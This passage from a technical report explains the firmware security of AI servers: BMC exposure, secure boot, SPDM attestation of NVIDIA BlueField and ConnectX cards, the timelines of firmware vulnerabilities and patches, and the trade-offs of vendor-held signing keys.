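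5. **Use a dedicated management port**, so that the BMC does not appear on the host's network by accident.

The ranking suits the flaws that Moore studied, but the first step would not have stopped CVE-2024-54085, which was in Redfish. It would not stop CVE-2026-20093 either, a flaw in Cisco's controllers that lets an attacker change an administrator's password with a web request, according to runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities*. In Moore's scan, about twice as many devices answered over Redfish as over IPMI. An operator who cannot do everything at once may therefore gain more by letting only a few administrative machines reach the BMCs. NVIDIA's advice begins with isolated management networks, and adds prompt firmware updates and monitoring of BMC logins and settings.

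The machines used to administer BMCs need protection too. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, open-source software for managing physical servers, that let a user with permission to deploy a server send arbitrary IPMI commands to its BMC. Operators had to update Ironic, because network rules would not have blocked commands from a system that was supposed to control the BMC.

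### Which attacks secure boot on the BMC would stop

The answers below assume that verification covers the boot loaders, the kernel and the root file system. Many BMCs verify less than this.

| Attack | Would secure boot on the BMC stop it? |
|---|---|
| Altered firmware in the BMC's flash, as with iLOBleed | Yes, at the BMC's next start |
| The login bypass in MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085 | No, because the flaw is in genuine firmware |
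| The OpenBMC login flaws | No, for the same reason |
| The memory error in AMI's login code | No, but the attacker's code is gone after a restart unless it has stored something elsewhere |
| Writing to the BMC's memory from the host | No, though any changes the attacker makes to verified code in flash would fail the next check |
| The altered configuration archive, CVE-2026-65221 | Probably not, because start-up checks rarely cover saved settings |
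| Booting the host from virtual media or disabling its Secure Boot | No, because the BMC is using its normal functions |

After a break-in through a login flaw, restarting a BMC with full secure boot removes code that exists only in memory, but it doesn't remove accounts the attacker added or undo settings they changed. The operator also has to install the fix for the flaw, reset the configuration, replace the passwords, and check the host's boot order and Secure Boot settings.

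## How network cards and DPUs boot and attest

A host with Secure Boot enabled and an uncompromised BMC can still depend on a compromised network card. The DPU is the most sensitive of these cards because cloud providers use it to isolate their customers from one another.

### Why providers rely on the DPU

A bare-metal customer could switch off any isolation software running on the host, so the provider keeps its controls on the DPU, between the host and the network. In a post about BlueField Astra, a design for its Vera Rubin servers, NVIDIA writes that cloud providers already run their control software on the Arm cores of BlueField cards. This software sets the rules for each customer's network and can also handle storage traffic and monitor the server from outside the customer's reach.

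An attacker who gained full control of the card could:

- read or alter any traffic passing through it that the host has not encrypted;
- change the rules that separate customers, then try to reach other customers' machines or the provider's own network;
- point the host to a different boot image, because the DPU answers the host's DHCP requests;
- stay on the card after the customer leaves, because reinstalling the host does not change the card's software.

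Host Secure Boot should still reject an unsigned boot image from a compromised DPU. But a host that boots over the network through the DPU receives every packet from it, so the DPU would be well placed to send the oversized ICMP message that exploits CVE-2026-97631. On the DGX B300, taking over a BlueField-3 would not by itself expose the traffic between GPUs, which goes through the ConnectX-8 cards.

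### From read-only memory to the Arm system

BlueField-3's first code is in ROM inside the chip, where nobody can change it. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes what happens next:

1. The ROM code reads a public key and the first piece of changeable firmware from storage outside the chip.
2. It hashes the key and compares the result with a hash that NVIDIA has burned into the chip's fuses.
3. If the hashes match, it uses the key to check the signature on the firmware.
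4. Each stage then checks the next one before running it. If a check fails, the card halts or enters a special state.

As with Intel Boot Guard, the fuses have to hold only a hash, and the full key can stay in ordinary flash.

On the Arm cores, the first firmware is Arm Trusted Firmware, open-source start-up code for Arm processors from the TF-A project. According to NVIDIA, it loads UEFI, which then loads the operating system. The boot image contains a separate certificate for the UEFI firmware, and NVIDIA lists BL2, an earlier boot stage, as the one that reads both the certificate and the firmware. In TF-A's documented default design, trust starts from the ROM code and the hash of the root key, and everything after that is either a boot loader image or a certificate.

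TF-A also lets developers use a test key, which could lead to the same mistake as PKfail if a manufacturer forgot to replace it. On a BlueField card, an administrator can check from the host or the card's own console for the status "GA Secured", which means that secure boot is on. This is a sensible check when a card arrives, but it is weaker evidence than a signed measurement because the card's own software reports the status.

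The main chip has two other sets of firmware. One runs the network functions, and the other runs on the Platform Security Controller (PSC), a separate part of the chip that serves as its internal root of trust.

### The part of secure boot that the operator controls

NVIDIA's signature checks cover the firmware up to and including UEFI. UEFI Secure Boot then checks the card's boot loader and operating system, using the same four databases as on a host.

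| | NVIDIA's firmware checks | UEFI Secure Boot on the card |
|---|---|---|
| What they protect | Firmware, from the first changeable code to UEFI | Boot loader and operating system |
| Where trust starts | A key hash in the chip's fuses | Certificates in the card's UEFI settings |
| Who can sign code | NVIDIA | NVIDIA, Microsoft and anyone whose certificate the operator adds |
| Can the operator turn them off? | Not on a secured card | Yes |

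NVIDIA ships the card with its own certificates as PK and KEK, and with one NVIDIA and one Microsoft certificate in db. The Microsoft certificate is included so that Ubuntu can boot, but NVIDIA notes that it also allows any other suitable boot loader signed by Microsoft. The card therefore needs dbx updates for the same reason a host does.

An operator who wants a different operating system can ask Microsoft to sign its shim. According to NVIDIA's *Arm OS Secure Boot (Configured from UEFI)*, the advantage of this method is that it doesn't require access to the card's console. Alternatively, the operator can add its own certificate to UEFI or to the shim. With its own keys, the operator doesn't need NVIDIA or Microsoft to sign the operating system, but NVIDIA warns that signing is complex and that the operator has to build special update files to install the keys.

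According to NVIDIA, deleting the platform key through Redfish turns off UEFI Secure Boot and puts the card back into setup mode. An attacker with an administrator's password for the DPU's BMC could do this and then boot an unsigned operating system on the card, although NVIDIA's checks would still reject unsigned firmware. NVIDIA advises against leaving UEFI Secure Boot off in production.

Signatures also don't protect the provider's configuration. The host can install a new boot image on the card through the RShim path unless the operator disables that path. A standard Ubuntu image with valid signatures would pass both sets of checks but would not contain the provider's isolation software.

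### SPDM, message by message

The card proves what it booted through SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model. DMTF, the industry body behind Redfish, publishes this protocol. One machine, the requester, asks for evidence, and the device responds. A full exchange has six steps:

1. **Version.** The requester sends GET_VERSION, and the device lists the versions of SPDM that it supports. NVIDIA gives version 1.1 for BlueField-3 and for ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9.
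2. **Capabilities.** With GET_CAPABILITIES, the requester finds out whether the device can present certificates, answer a challenge and sign measurements.
3. **Algorithms.** The requester sends NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS with the hash and signature algorithms it accepts, and the device chooses from them.
4. **Certificates.** GET_DIGESTS returns a hash of each certificate chain on the device. If the requester does not already have the chain, it downloads it with GET_CERTIFICATE.
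5. **Challenge.** The requester sends CHALLENGE with a nonce. The device signs a hash of the conversation so far, including the nonce, with the private key that matches its last certificate.
6. **Measurements.** The requester sends GET_MEASUREMENTS with a new nonce and the numbers of the entries it wants. The device returns the entries and a signature.

In version 1.1, the last signature covers only the measurement messages:

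signature = Sign(device key, H(request ‖ response))

The request contains the nonce, so the device cannot have prepared the signature in advance. Before version 1.2, the measurement signature does not cover the earlier version, capability and algorithm messages, so it would remain valid if someone altered them, for example to force a weaker algorithm. The challenge in step 5 detects such a change because its signature covers those messages.

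### How a request reaches the card

A remote verifier sends a Redfish request to the DPU's BMC because it cannot send SPDM messages directly to a chip inside a server. The BMC passes the request to the chip over the card's internal management bus, where messages follow a format called MCTP.

NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* lists two targets on a BlueField card:

- Bluefield_DPU_IRoT is the PSC, the chip's internal root of trust. It holds the measurements of the Arm and network firmware.
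- Bluefield_ERoT is the external root of trust. It holds the measurements of the DPU's BMC.

The verifier has to query both the PSC and the BMC on each card, because a good result from the PSC is no evidence about the BMC's firmware. A DGX B300 has two BlueField-3 cards, so the verifier needs four queries for those cards alone.

Each query works as follows:

1. The verifier downloads the target's certificate chain from the BMC.
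2. It generates a random 32-byte nonce and sends it to the BMC with the numbers of the measurements it wants. If it gives no numbers, it gets all of them.
3. The BMC starts the SPDM exchange and immediately returns a task number.
4. The verifier checks the task until its state is "Completed".
5. It downloads the signed measurements. In NVIDIA's example, the hash algorithm is SHA-512 and the signature algorithm is ECDSA on the P-384 elliptic curve.
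6. It checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce on its own machine.

The BMC only carries the messages. An attacker who controls it can block a query or replay an old answer, but the old answer contains the wrong nonce, and the BMC does not have the key to sign a new one. As with a TPM quote, the attacker might still relay the query to a healthy card elsewhere, so the verifier needs a record of which card certificate belongs to each server.

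SPDM also makes up for the lack of authentication that Moore found on the management bus. A component impersonating a BlueField card cannot produce NVIDIA's certificate chain and a matching signature. It could still send malformed messages to the BMC, because the BMC has to read a message before anyone can check a signature in it.

The BMC records each measurement request in its event log. The sample entry shows only that the request arrived, not whether the result was acceptable, so the verifier has to keep its own record of the outcome.

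### Certificates L1 to L6

The PSC's certificate chain has six levels. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* explains where each comes from:

| Level | Origin | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3 | Part of every BlueField-3 image | The card's firmware image |
| L4 | NVIDIA adds it during production | Write-protected memory |
| L5 | The card generates it at boot | Volatile memory inside the chip |
| L6 | The card generates it at boot | Volatile memory inside the chip |

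The private key for L6 signs the measurements. L5 contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and L6 contains a hash of the runtime firmware. This follows the DICE method.

A verifier should use L4 to recognise an individual card. L4 stays the same when NVIDIA releases new firmware, but L5 and L6 can change with any update. An inventory that identified cards by L6 would list an existing card as new whenever an update changed its L6.

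General-purpose attestation software may fail to find the firmware hashes in L5 and L6 unless it has a special rule for BlueField-3. Each certificate extension has a registered number that determines how software should read it. BlueField-3 follows an early draft of the Trusted Computing Group's standard and puts the hashes under a number that the group has reserved for a different structure.

The card can also store the customer's certificate chains in additional slots. The Redfish interface supports only slot 0, which holds NVIDIA's chain, so a customer who wants to use its own chain has to query the card another way.

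### The eleven measurements

NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* defines the entries that the PSC returns. The last column refers to CoRIM files, in which NVIDIA publishes reference values.

| Entry | What it contains | Reference value in a CoRIM file? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version of the measurement list | Yes |
| 2 | Hash of the PSC firmware | Yes |
| 3 | Hash of the network firmware | Yes |
| 4 | Hash of the Arm firmware | Yes |
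| 5 | Hash of the network firmware's rollback counters | No |
| 6 | Hash of the Arm firmware's rollback counters | No |
| 7 | Hash of the network security configuration | No |
| 8 | Hash of the Arm security configuration | No |
| 9 | Hash of the security configuration of the PSC's first changeable code | No |
| 10 | Hash of the security configuration of the PSC's runtime firmware | No |
| 11 | Manufacturer and model numbers | Yes |

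Each hash is a 64-byte SHA-512 value. Entry 1 comes first because the meaning of the other entries can change between versions of the list.

No entry in the list covers the card's operating system, which runs the provider's isolation software. A card could therefore return approved values for all its firmware while running the wrong kernel or no isolation software. The provider needs other evidence about the operating system, such as a fresh installation from an image it controls. The list also has no separate entry for the UEFI Secure Boot databases. Entry 8 may reflect some of these settings, but NVIDIA does not specify what goes into the hash.

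### How CoRIM files supply reference values

A CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest) is a compact binary file that contains one or more records called CoMIDs, each listing the expected measurements for one module. For BlueField-3, NVIDIA uses one CoMID for the main chip, with the hashes in entries 2 and 4, and another for the network firmware, with the hash in entry 3. Both also contain entries 1 and 11, which a verifier uses to match a record to the right model and list version.

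Suppose an operator has approved one firmware release for all its BlueField-3 cards. After checking the signature on a card's measurements, the verifier goes through these steps:

1. It reads entries 1 and 11 to identify the list version and the model.
2. It finds the CoRIM file for that model and the approved release.
3. It compares entries 2 and 4 with the main chip's CoMID.
4. It compares entry 3 with the network CoMID.
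5. It rejects the card if any of these values differs.

NVIDIA planned to offer the CoRIM files for BlueField-3 through an online service from April 2025, and it posts those for ConnectX-7 on the firmware download page. A CoRIM file identifies genuine firmware, but the operator still has to decide which genuine releases are safe. If the verifier keeps the files for a vulnerable release, it will continue to accept cards running that release.

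A failed update may also cause a mismatch. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* describes a fault in updates to version 3.4.0 of DOCA, the BlueField software package. The update has to reset the external root of trust, and the reset sometimes makes the card hang and restart partway through the installation. The new code for the BMC and its root of trust then does not take effect, and the network firmware update stops before it finishes. A verifier that expected the new release would correctly reject the card, even though nobody had attacked it. The operator has to restart the external root of trust and run the update again.

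### What to do about entries 5 to 10

NVIDIA's reference integrity manifest files probably omit entries 5 to 10 because their values are specific to each card, so a single published value would not fit every card. NVIDIA labels these entries "instance-based". Its *Reference Integrity Manifest* states that the files include only measurements that affect a device's security, but this cannot explain the omission, because the omitted entries include rollback counters and security settings, which do affect security.

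A verifier that ignored them would accept a card with approved firmware but weakened security settings, and would miss a difference in rollback protection.

The alternative is to record a baseline for each card. The operator first installs approved firmware, confirms that the card is in the "GA Secured" state and applies the intended settings. The verifier then requests all eleven measurements with a fresh nonce and stores entries 5 to 10 and the card's L4 certificate. At every later check, it compares the new values with the stored ones. A hash does not show which setting changed or how, so the operator also needs a maintenance record to interpret a difference.

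| Card | Difference from the baseline | Maintenance record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Nothing relevant | Accept |
| B | Entry 6 | Operator updated the Arm firmware and raised its minimum version | Accept after confirming entry 4, then store the new value |
| C | Entry 8 | No work on this card | Keep it out of service and investigate |
| D | New L4 certificate and different values in entries 5 to 10 | Technician replaced the card | Enrol it as a new card |

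If someone tampered with the settings before delivery, the verifier's first reading will record the altered values as normal, just as it would with a PKfail test key. Comparing several new cards of the same model and release may help, because a card that differs from the rest deserves attention. But if the hashes include something unique to each card, they will all differ and the comparison is useless. The operator then has to ask NVIDIA what goes into the hashes or how to check the settings directly.

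### ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9

NVIDIA's newer network cards report more information, and in a more useful form. The ConnectX columns below describe version 1.3.0 of the lists in NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* and *ConnectX-9 Measurements*. "Published" means NVIDIA includes a reference value in its CoRIM files.

| Measurement | BlueField-3 | ConnectX-8 | ConnectX-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSC and network firmware hashes | Published | Published | Published |
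| Hashes of four firmware configurations | Not in the list | Published | Published |
| Firmware version and security version numbers | Not in the list | Published | Published |
| Rollback protection | Two hashes, not published | Minimum versions as plain numbers, not published | As ConnectX-8 |
| General hardware configuration hash | Not in the list | Published | Not published |
| Debug token status | Not in the list | Published | Published |
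| Firmware hashes from L5 and L6 | Not in the list | Published | Published |

Rollback protection is easier to check when a card reports its counters as plain numbers rather than hashes. Suppose a ConnectX-8 card reports network firmware with a security version of 5 and a minimum of 3. The verifier can determine that the card would still accept releases with security versions 3 and 4, and can apply one rule, such as "the minimum must be at least 5", to the whole fleet. BlueField-3 hashes its counters, so the verifier can detect only that they have changed.

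Debug tokens unlock diagnostic functions that could weaken a card's protections. For each of three kinds of token, a ConnectX card reports whether a token is in use and whether one has been applied since the last reset. The reference value has every bit clear, so a card fails the check if a token has been applied since the last reset, even if a technician has already removed it.

The hashes from L5 and L6 can reveal altered firmware that the measurement list would miss. The root of trust's firmware supplies that list, so if an attacker got altered runtime firmware past NVIDIA's signature check, that firmware could report the approved hash in entry 2. It could not change the hash in L6, which an earlier stage put there. A verifier would detect the alteration only if it had the expected L6 hash to compare against. NVIDIA publishes that value for ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9, but BlueField-3's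 measurement list has no such entry. An operator can instead collect the L6 hash from several BlueField-3 cards that run the same release, and reject any card whose hash differs.

The main regression from ConnectX-8 to ConnectX-9 is that the general hardware configuration hash has no published value. A ConnectX-8 policy that requires this hash to match a published value would therefore reject every ConnectX-9 card, so the operator has to move the hash to the per-card baseline.

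A verifier should read entry 1 first because the meanings of some other entries in the ConnectX-8 lists change between versions. Entry 18 held device identifiers in version 1.1.0, an unused placeholder in version 1.2.0 and the minimum security versions in version 1.3.0. Entry 14, the debug token status, was a placeholder with every bit set in version 1.1.0, so a verifier that applied the newer rule would conclude that all the debug tokens were in use.

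### BlueField-4 and Astra

With BlueField-3, the DPU controls the network that connects users to the cluster, while software on the host usually configures the cards that connect the GPUs. A bare-metal customer controls that host. NVIDIA designed Astra to move the configuration of these cards off the host.

In Astra, each ConnectX-9 card has a dedicated connection to a BlueField-4 DPU. The provider sends its rules to the DPU over a separate management port, the DPU programs the cards, and the cards enforce the rules in hardware. The customer can use the cards to move data between GPUs but cannot see or change the provider's configuration. According to NVIDIA, this is the first time a DPU has controlled all network traffic to and from a server of this kind.

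This design should stop a customer with administrator rights on the host from changing the rules on the GPU network. It also makes the DPU a more valuable target, because an attacker who took over the BlueField-4 could change the isolation rules on both networks, whereas a BlueField-3 normally controls only one.

Attestation of the DPU therefore matters more under Astra, but NVIDIA has documented less about it. Its announcement describes the connections and services, but not how BlueField-4 boots or proves its firmware state. Version 5.0 of NVIDIA's attestation guide for network devices lists ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 as supported, but not BlueField-4. The new card may well have equivalent functions, but an operator should ask NVIDIA for the card's certificate chain, measurement list and CoRIM files before buying.

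### Firmware flaws in DPUs and network cards

Several flaws published in 2025 and 2026 could let an attacker run code on these cards. Exploiting the most serious ones requires only limited access from a virtual machine.

| Flaw | Vulnerable part | What the attacker needs | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23299 | Management interface of BlueField and ConnectX | High privileges | 6.7 |
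| CVE-2025-23350 | Command interface of BlueField and ConnectX | Access to a virtual function | 9.0 |
| CVE-2025-23351 | Command interface of BlueField and ConnectX | Access to a virtual function | 9.0 |
| CVE-2026-65094 | Virtio-Net on BlueField-3 | Low privileges in a virtual machine | 9.0 |

A virtual function is a share of a network card that a hypervisor assigns to one virtual machine, so the machine can send traffic without going through the hypervisor. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) describes how crafted input from such a machine can make the card write outside the intended area of its memory. A customer might then run code on the card meant to isolate them. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in firmware 46.3008 and in three older release lines it still supports. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) describes the second flaw identically. NVIDIA published both on 1 July 2026.

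Virtio-Net is the software that presents a BlueField-3 to virtual machines as a standard network device. An attacker can use a crafted message to make it write chosen data to a chosen memory address, according to Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks*. NVIDIA found the flaw itself and knew of no attacks at disclosure. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) dates the fixes to 28 July. The first fixed version in the main release line is 25.10.6.

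Secure boot would not prevent any of these attacks, because NVIDIA signed the vulnerable code. Attestation can help an operator find cards that still need the ConnectX or BlueField firmware fixes, since the hash of the network firmware changes with each release. It is less useful for Virtio-Net, which runs as a service on the card's Arm operating system, because none of the eleven measurements covers that system. The operator has to check the installed Virtio-Net version another way.

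Fixes can be slow to reach customers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23299* is dated 22 October 2025, but Dell did not announce a fix for its PowerEdge servers until 2026, in *DSA-2026-121*. In September 2025, a UAE Cyber Security Council advisory on earlier BlueField and ConnectX flaws still listed the fix for the older ConnectX-4 Lx as pending.

Attackers can also get in through the DPU's BMC. Moore's 2026 study includes BlueField-3 in a table of seven products that tracks five steps of an attack, from a session without a password to control of the host. The table separates steps he demonstrated from those he achieved only in part or did not establish, so BlueField-3's inclusion is not evidence that he completed all five on that card. His examples of attacks on physical hardware involve HPE and Supermicro machines, so his work on BlueField-3 probably relied on firmware analysis or emulation.

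Moore also tested OpenBMC's IPMI service, which has its own entry in a later version of the table. NVIDIA builds on OpenBMC, but runZero's list of affected products does not include BlueField. Until NVIDIA clarifies whether the OpenBMC login flaws affect these cards, an operator can protect each DPU's BMC like the server's own, as long as the verifier can still reach the DPU BMC's Redfish interface.

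## What follows when vendors hold the keys

An operator who finds a flaw in a BlueField-3's firmware cannot repair it, because the card runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Most of the other computers in an AI server have the same restriction. The operator therefore relies on each vendor to fix flaws, protect its signing key and keep supporting the product.

### Keys in fuses and locked processors

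Intel Boot Guard relies on a key hash that the server manufacturer fuses into the chipset. Under a strict profile, the machine's owner can never replace the first part of the UEFI firmware, even with a version it has reviewed and compiled itself. The owner cannot get around this by enrolling its own Secure Boot keys.

On AMD servers with Platform Secure Boot, the lock is in the processor and moves with it. ServeTheHome's *AMD PSB Vendor Locks EPYC CPUs for Enhanced Security at a Cost* describes how this affects spare parts and resale. The site's testers first noticed the lock in 2018, when an EPYC processor that had been in a Dell server would not work in their other machines. AMD told ServeTheHome that it ships processors unlocked. The first motherboard with the feature enabled sets fuses in the processor, which from then on works only in boards that use the same signing key.

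Dell acknowledged the trade-off in 2020. It thought customers rarely needed to move processors to other brands' servers, and it preferred to err on the side of security. Lenovo has confirmed that it also locks EPYC processors, according to ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs*. A processor locked to Dell will therefore not work in a Lenovo server with PSB enabled.

HPE first told the site that it used AMD's feature, then corrected itself. It puts its root of trust in its own BMC chip and does not fuse keys into AMD processors. A manufacturer can therefore check the host's firmware without locking the processor, but this approach leaves wiring exposed, as any external root of trust does.

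A locked processor looks the same as an unlocked one, so ServeTheHome recommends recording which server each processor came from. An operator that pools spare parts across brands also needs each manufacturer's current policy, since Dell's and HPE's statements are six years old.

### Reference values and closed code

NVIDIA both vouches for its network cards and supplies the measurements that a verifier should expect from them. An operator can check a card against NVIDIA's list of measurements but has no independent way to check the list. Checking the list would require the firmware's source code and a build process that reproduces NVIDIA's file exactly. An operator who records the hashes of new cards can tell whether a card has changed since, but not what its firmware does.

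Closed source code also makes flaws harder for customers to find, although NVIDIA's team found some in AMI's BMC firmware. Some vendors encrypt their firmware files. This hinders honest reviewers more than a determined attacker, who may need to extract the key from only one unit.

### Updates and features behind a licence

Some manufacturers also charge for updates or for the features that protect them. HP, as the company then was, limited ProLiant server firmware to customers with a warranty or support agreement from 19 February 2014. Channel Futures' *HP Restricts ProLiant Firmware Updates to Warranty Customers* (2014) quotes an HP vice president who called firmware "valuable intellectual property". The terms now differ by manufacturer and by component:

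- **HPE.** Customers need a warranty or support agreement to download the Service Pack for ProLiant, which combines many updates. Without one, they also have to ask HPE or a reseller for UEFI firmware and programmable logic updates. BMC firmware, drivers and "safety and security firmware" are available to everyone.
- **Supermicro.** On some boards, installing UEFI or BMC firmware through Redfish requires a paid licence, according to fwupd's *Supermicro BMC License*. Supermicro includes System Lockdown in a licence that it sells for each server.
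- **Dell.** Dell's *OpenManage Portfolio Software Licensing Guide* covers licences for Secured Component Verification, which checks a server's parts against a factory record, and for a key manager. On an older generation of Dell's BMC, the Enterprise licence added two-factor login, a lockdown mode and automatic updates from a repository, according to Blades Made Simple.

HPE's restricted and security firmware categories overlap. The fix for CVE-2026-97631, the network boot flaw, falls in the restricted category because it is a UEFI firmware update for ProLiant servers, but it is also security firmware. An owner of an old ProLiant Gen10 should find out which rule applies before the next urgent fix. HPE also warns in the description of its paid update service that updates may require an active support agreement.

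A licence probably costs little relative to new GPU servers, but the restrictions are more serious for machines that have changed owners or are out of warranty. Supermicro's keys don't expire, but each works with only one BMC, according to Supermicro's *Software License Key Activation Usage*, so a replacement motherboard presumably needs a new key. Machines without the necessary licences may also lack remote updates or lockdown when an attack begins.

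### One patch, from AMI to the operator

CVE-2024-54085, the login flaw in AMI's MegaRAC software, shows how long a BMC fix can take to reach customers. Eclypsium found the flaw in late 2024 while examining AMI's fix for an earlier one. The table shows the fix's path from AMI through the server manufacturers to their customers.

| Date in 2025 | Days since AMI's fix | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 0 | AMI releases its fix, and HPE publishes an advisory for the Cray XD670, a server for AI and scientific computing |
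| 18 March | 7 | Eclypsium publishes details of the flaw |
| 4 April | 24 | NetApp lists StorageGRID storage appliances as affected |
| 17 April | 37 | Lenovo releases its patch |
| 25 April | 45 | Gigabyte announces that fixed firmware "will be available" |
| 13 May | 63 | Siemens discloses that one of its industrial computers is affected, but has no fix yet |
| 15 May | 65 | NetApp decides not to fix five other server models |
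| 25 June | 106 | CISA lists the flaw as one that attackers have exploited |
| 16 July | 127 | CISA's deadline for US federal agencies to act |
| 30 July | 141 | NetApp publishes a fix for the StorageGRID appliances |
| 12 August | 154 | Siemens publishes its fix |

The dates for Lenovo and for AMI's release come from Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025). That article dates HPE's update to 20 March, but other evidence points to 11 March. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2025) reported that HPE published a critical advisory on that date for Cray XD670 machines with BMC firmware older than version 1.19. The Centre did not name the flaw, but on 18 March the UAE Cyber Security Council's *Critical Vulnerability in HPE Cray XD670 Servers* (2025) linked that version to AMI's Redfish flaw.

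The date on a patch may not be the date the vendor released it. Asus dated its patches between 12 and 28 March, but Network World noticed them only in late April and could not confirm when Asus had posted them. Gigabyte's *AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025) listed version numbers for the promised firmware fixes but gave no download date.

An operator's exposure after it learns of a flaw has two parts:

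exposure = (release of fix − disclosure) + (installation − release of fix)

The operator controls only the second part, installing the fix. HPE's customers could begin almost at once, although they had to schedule downtime for the installation, according to Eclypsium in The Hacker News' *New Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability* (2025). For the Siemens computer, the first part, waiting for the fix, lasted 91 days, according to the dates in the advisory from Siemens (2025). CISA listed the flaw as exploited 48 days before that wait ended.

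StorageGRID customers waited 117 days for a fix after NetApp told them which appliances were affected (NetApp, 2025). NetApp declined to fix five models. While StorageGRID customers waited, it advised them to unplug the BMC's network port or restrict access with a firewall. Unplugging the port stops administrators from controlling the machine's power and console remotely, so they may have to walk to it to repair a failed start.

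In mid-May, CISA's *Siemens IPC RS-828A* reported no known attacks that used the flaw. Six weeks later, CISA listed the flaw as exploited and instructed federal agencies to apply the vendor's mitigations or, if none were available, to stop using the product, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. The NetApp and Siemens fixes both came after CISA's deadline.

Storage appliances and industrial computers are not AI servers, and HPE's same-day advisory shows that the process can be fast. But customers cannot make a manufacturer hurry. Host firmware fixes also come through the server manufacturer. When AMD (2026) disclosed flaws in EPYC processors in February, it supplied fixes to server manufacturers and told customers to get the UEFI update from them.

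Revocations can also be delayed. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) describes a case from July 2024, when Microsoft published additions to dbx that blocked vulnerable boot programs, but the UEFI Forum's own list did not include those additions. Devices that took their updates from the Forum's list continued to trust the programs for about six months.

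### The case for vendor control

Vendor control has advantages when several parties share a machine. If a bare-metal tenant's administrator rights were enough to enrol a new firmware key, the tenant could install firmware that stayed after the rental ended. A fused key prevents this, and also stops a careless technician or an intruder with the operator's passwords from installing their own firmware. A switch to turn off the check would be convenient for the owner, but any of these people could try to exploit it.

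Processor locking also discourages theft, because a stolen processor will not work in another manufacturer's server. Tom's Hardware's *Lenovo Locks Threadripper 5000 Pro CPUs to P620 Workstation Systems* points out that thieves who have systems from the same manufacturer can still use the processor. Platform Secure Boot is a feature of AMD's processors, so it does not protect the GPUs, which are usually worth far more.

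Vendors can also protect signing keys better than many operators would on their own. A vendor can pay once for dedicated signing hardware, strict access rules and specialist staff, and all its customers benefit.

Vendor-held keys reduce the average number of exposed servers only if the vendor is less likely to leak its key than each customer is to leak its own. Suppose that 100 operators have 1,000 servers each, and that each operator has a 2% chance of leaking its own signing key in a given year. On average, leaks would expose 2,000 servers a year. If one vendor holds a single key for all of them and has a 1% chance of leaking it, the average falls to 1,000. But a leak at the vendor exposes all 100,000 servers at once, and if the key's hash is in fuses, they stay exposed until somebody replaces the hardware.

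### How vendors have handled their keys

In 2023 the ransomware group Money Message broke into the computer manufacturer MSI and released source code and private keys. Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) counted firmware image signing keys for 57 products and Boot Guard keys for 166. Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security Repercussions for Years* had earlier put the Boot Guard figure at 116.

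An attacker with the Boot Guard keys can sign altered UEFI firmware that the affected machines accept as genuine. Other researchers confirmed this by installing a modified image on an MSI device, according to Binarly's *Dissecting Intel’s Explanation of Key Usage in Integrated Firmware Images (IFWI)* (2023). The keys that protect MSI's update files had also leaked. Binarly argues that an attacker with both sets of keys needs only administrator rights on the operating system, not physical access, to install the firmware.

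Replacing Boot Guard's second key, which should have limited the damage, would not help because the leak included private keys for both manifests. An attacker could approve a second key of their own, and MSI cannot replace the first key in machines it has already sold.

Binarly concluded that MSI had stored its keys in its source code and used some of them for several products. It also reported that the leak affected devices from Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro. Supermicro told ServeTheHome at the time that, based on its review so far, its products were not affected (*Intel Boot Guard OEM Private Key Allegedly Leaked*, 2023). Intel was still investigating, but stressed that system manufacturers generate Boot Guard keys, which are not Intel's signing keys.

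Intel later acknowledged that some production systems contained example keys from its reference code. This is the same kind of mistake as PKfail, and it explains how competing manufacturers could end up with the same key. Binarly names processor generations that are mainly for laptops and desktops, so the MSI leak is not evidence that many AI servers are exposed.

Matrosov and Pagani also list a 2022 leak from LC/FC, which makes computers for Lenovo, and a 2025 leak from the laptop maker Clevo, which had left Boot Guard private keys in a firmware update package.

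Another of their examples affects servers directly. AMD's processors check a signature on each microcode update. Google researchers discovered that AMD had built this check around an example key from a NIST publication, and had reused that key from the first Zen generation to at least the fourth. Because the key was public, the researchers did not have to steal it to create updates that the processors accepted. One of these updates made the random number instruction always return 4.

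These failures undermine the claim that keeping a vendor's keys in one place is enough to protect them well, but they don't show that operators would have done better. Matrosov and Pagani recommend that vendors store private keys in dedicated hardware and keep test keys out of products. Vendors also need a way to retire a leaked key. AMD's fuses hold a key revision number that allows this, but Boot Guard's first key is permanent and can't be retired.

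### Sharing control with the owner

A device can require its firmware to be signed by both the vendor and the owner. Caliptra's firmware carries both signatures, so an attacker with a stolen vendor key would still need the owner's key to install malicious firmware. The October 2025 release added support for ownership transfer, which lets a new owner take control of which code is approved.

When a device requires firmware to be signed by both the vendor and the operator, the operator can block a vendor's release but cannot run its own repair without the vendor's signature. Dual signatures therefore reduce the damage from a leaked key but do not shorten the wait for a patch. They also require the operator to protect its own key against loss.

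BlueField-3's extra certificate slots offer less control. If an operator installs its own certificate chain in one of them on each card, a verifier could distinguish the operator's enrolled cards from other genuine BlueField-3 cards without relying on NVIDIA's root certificate for their identity. This does not change who signs the firmware or who supplies the reference values, and the operator cannot use these slots over Redfish.

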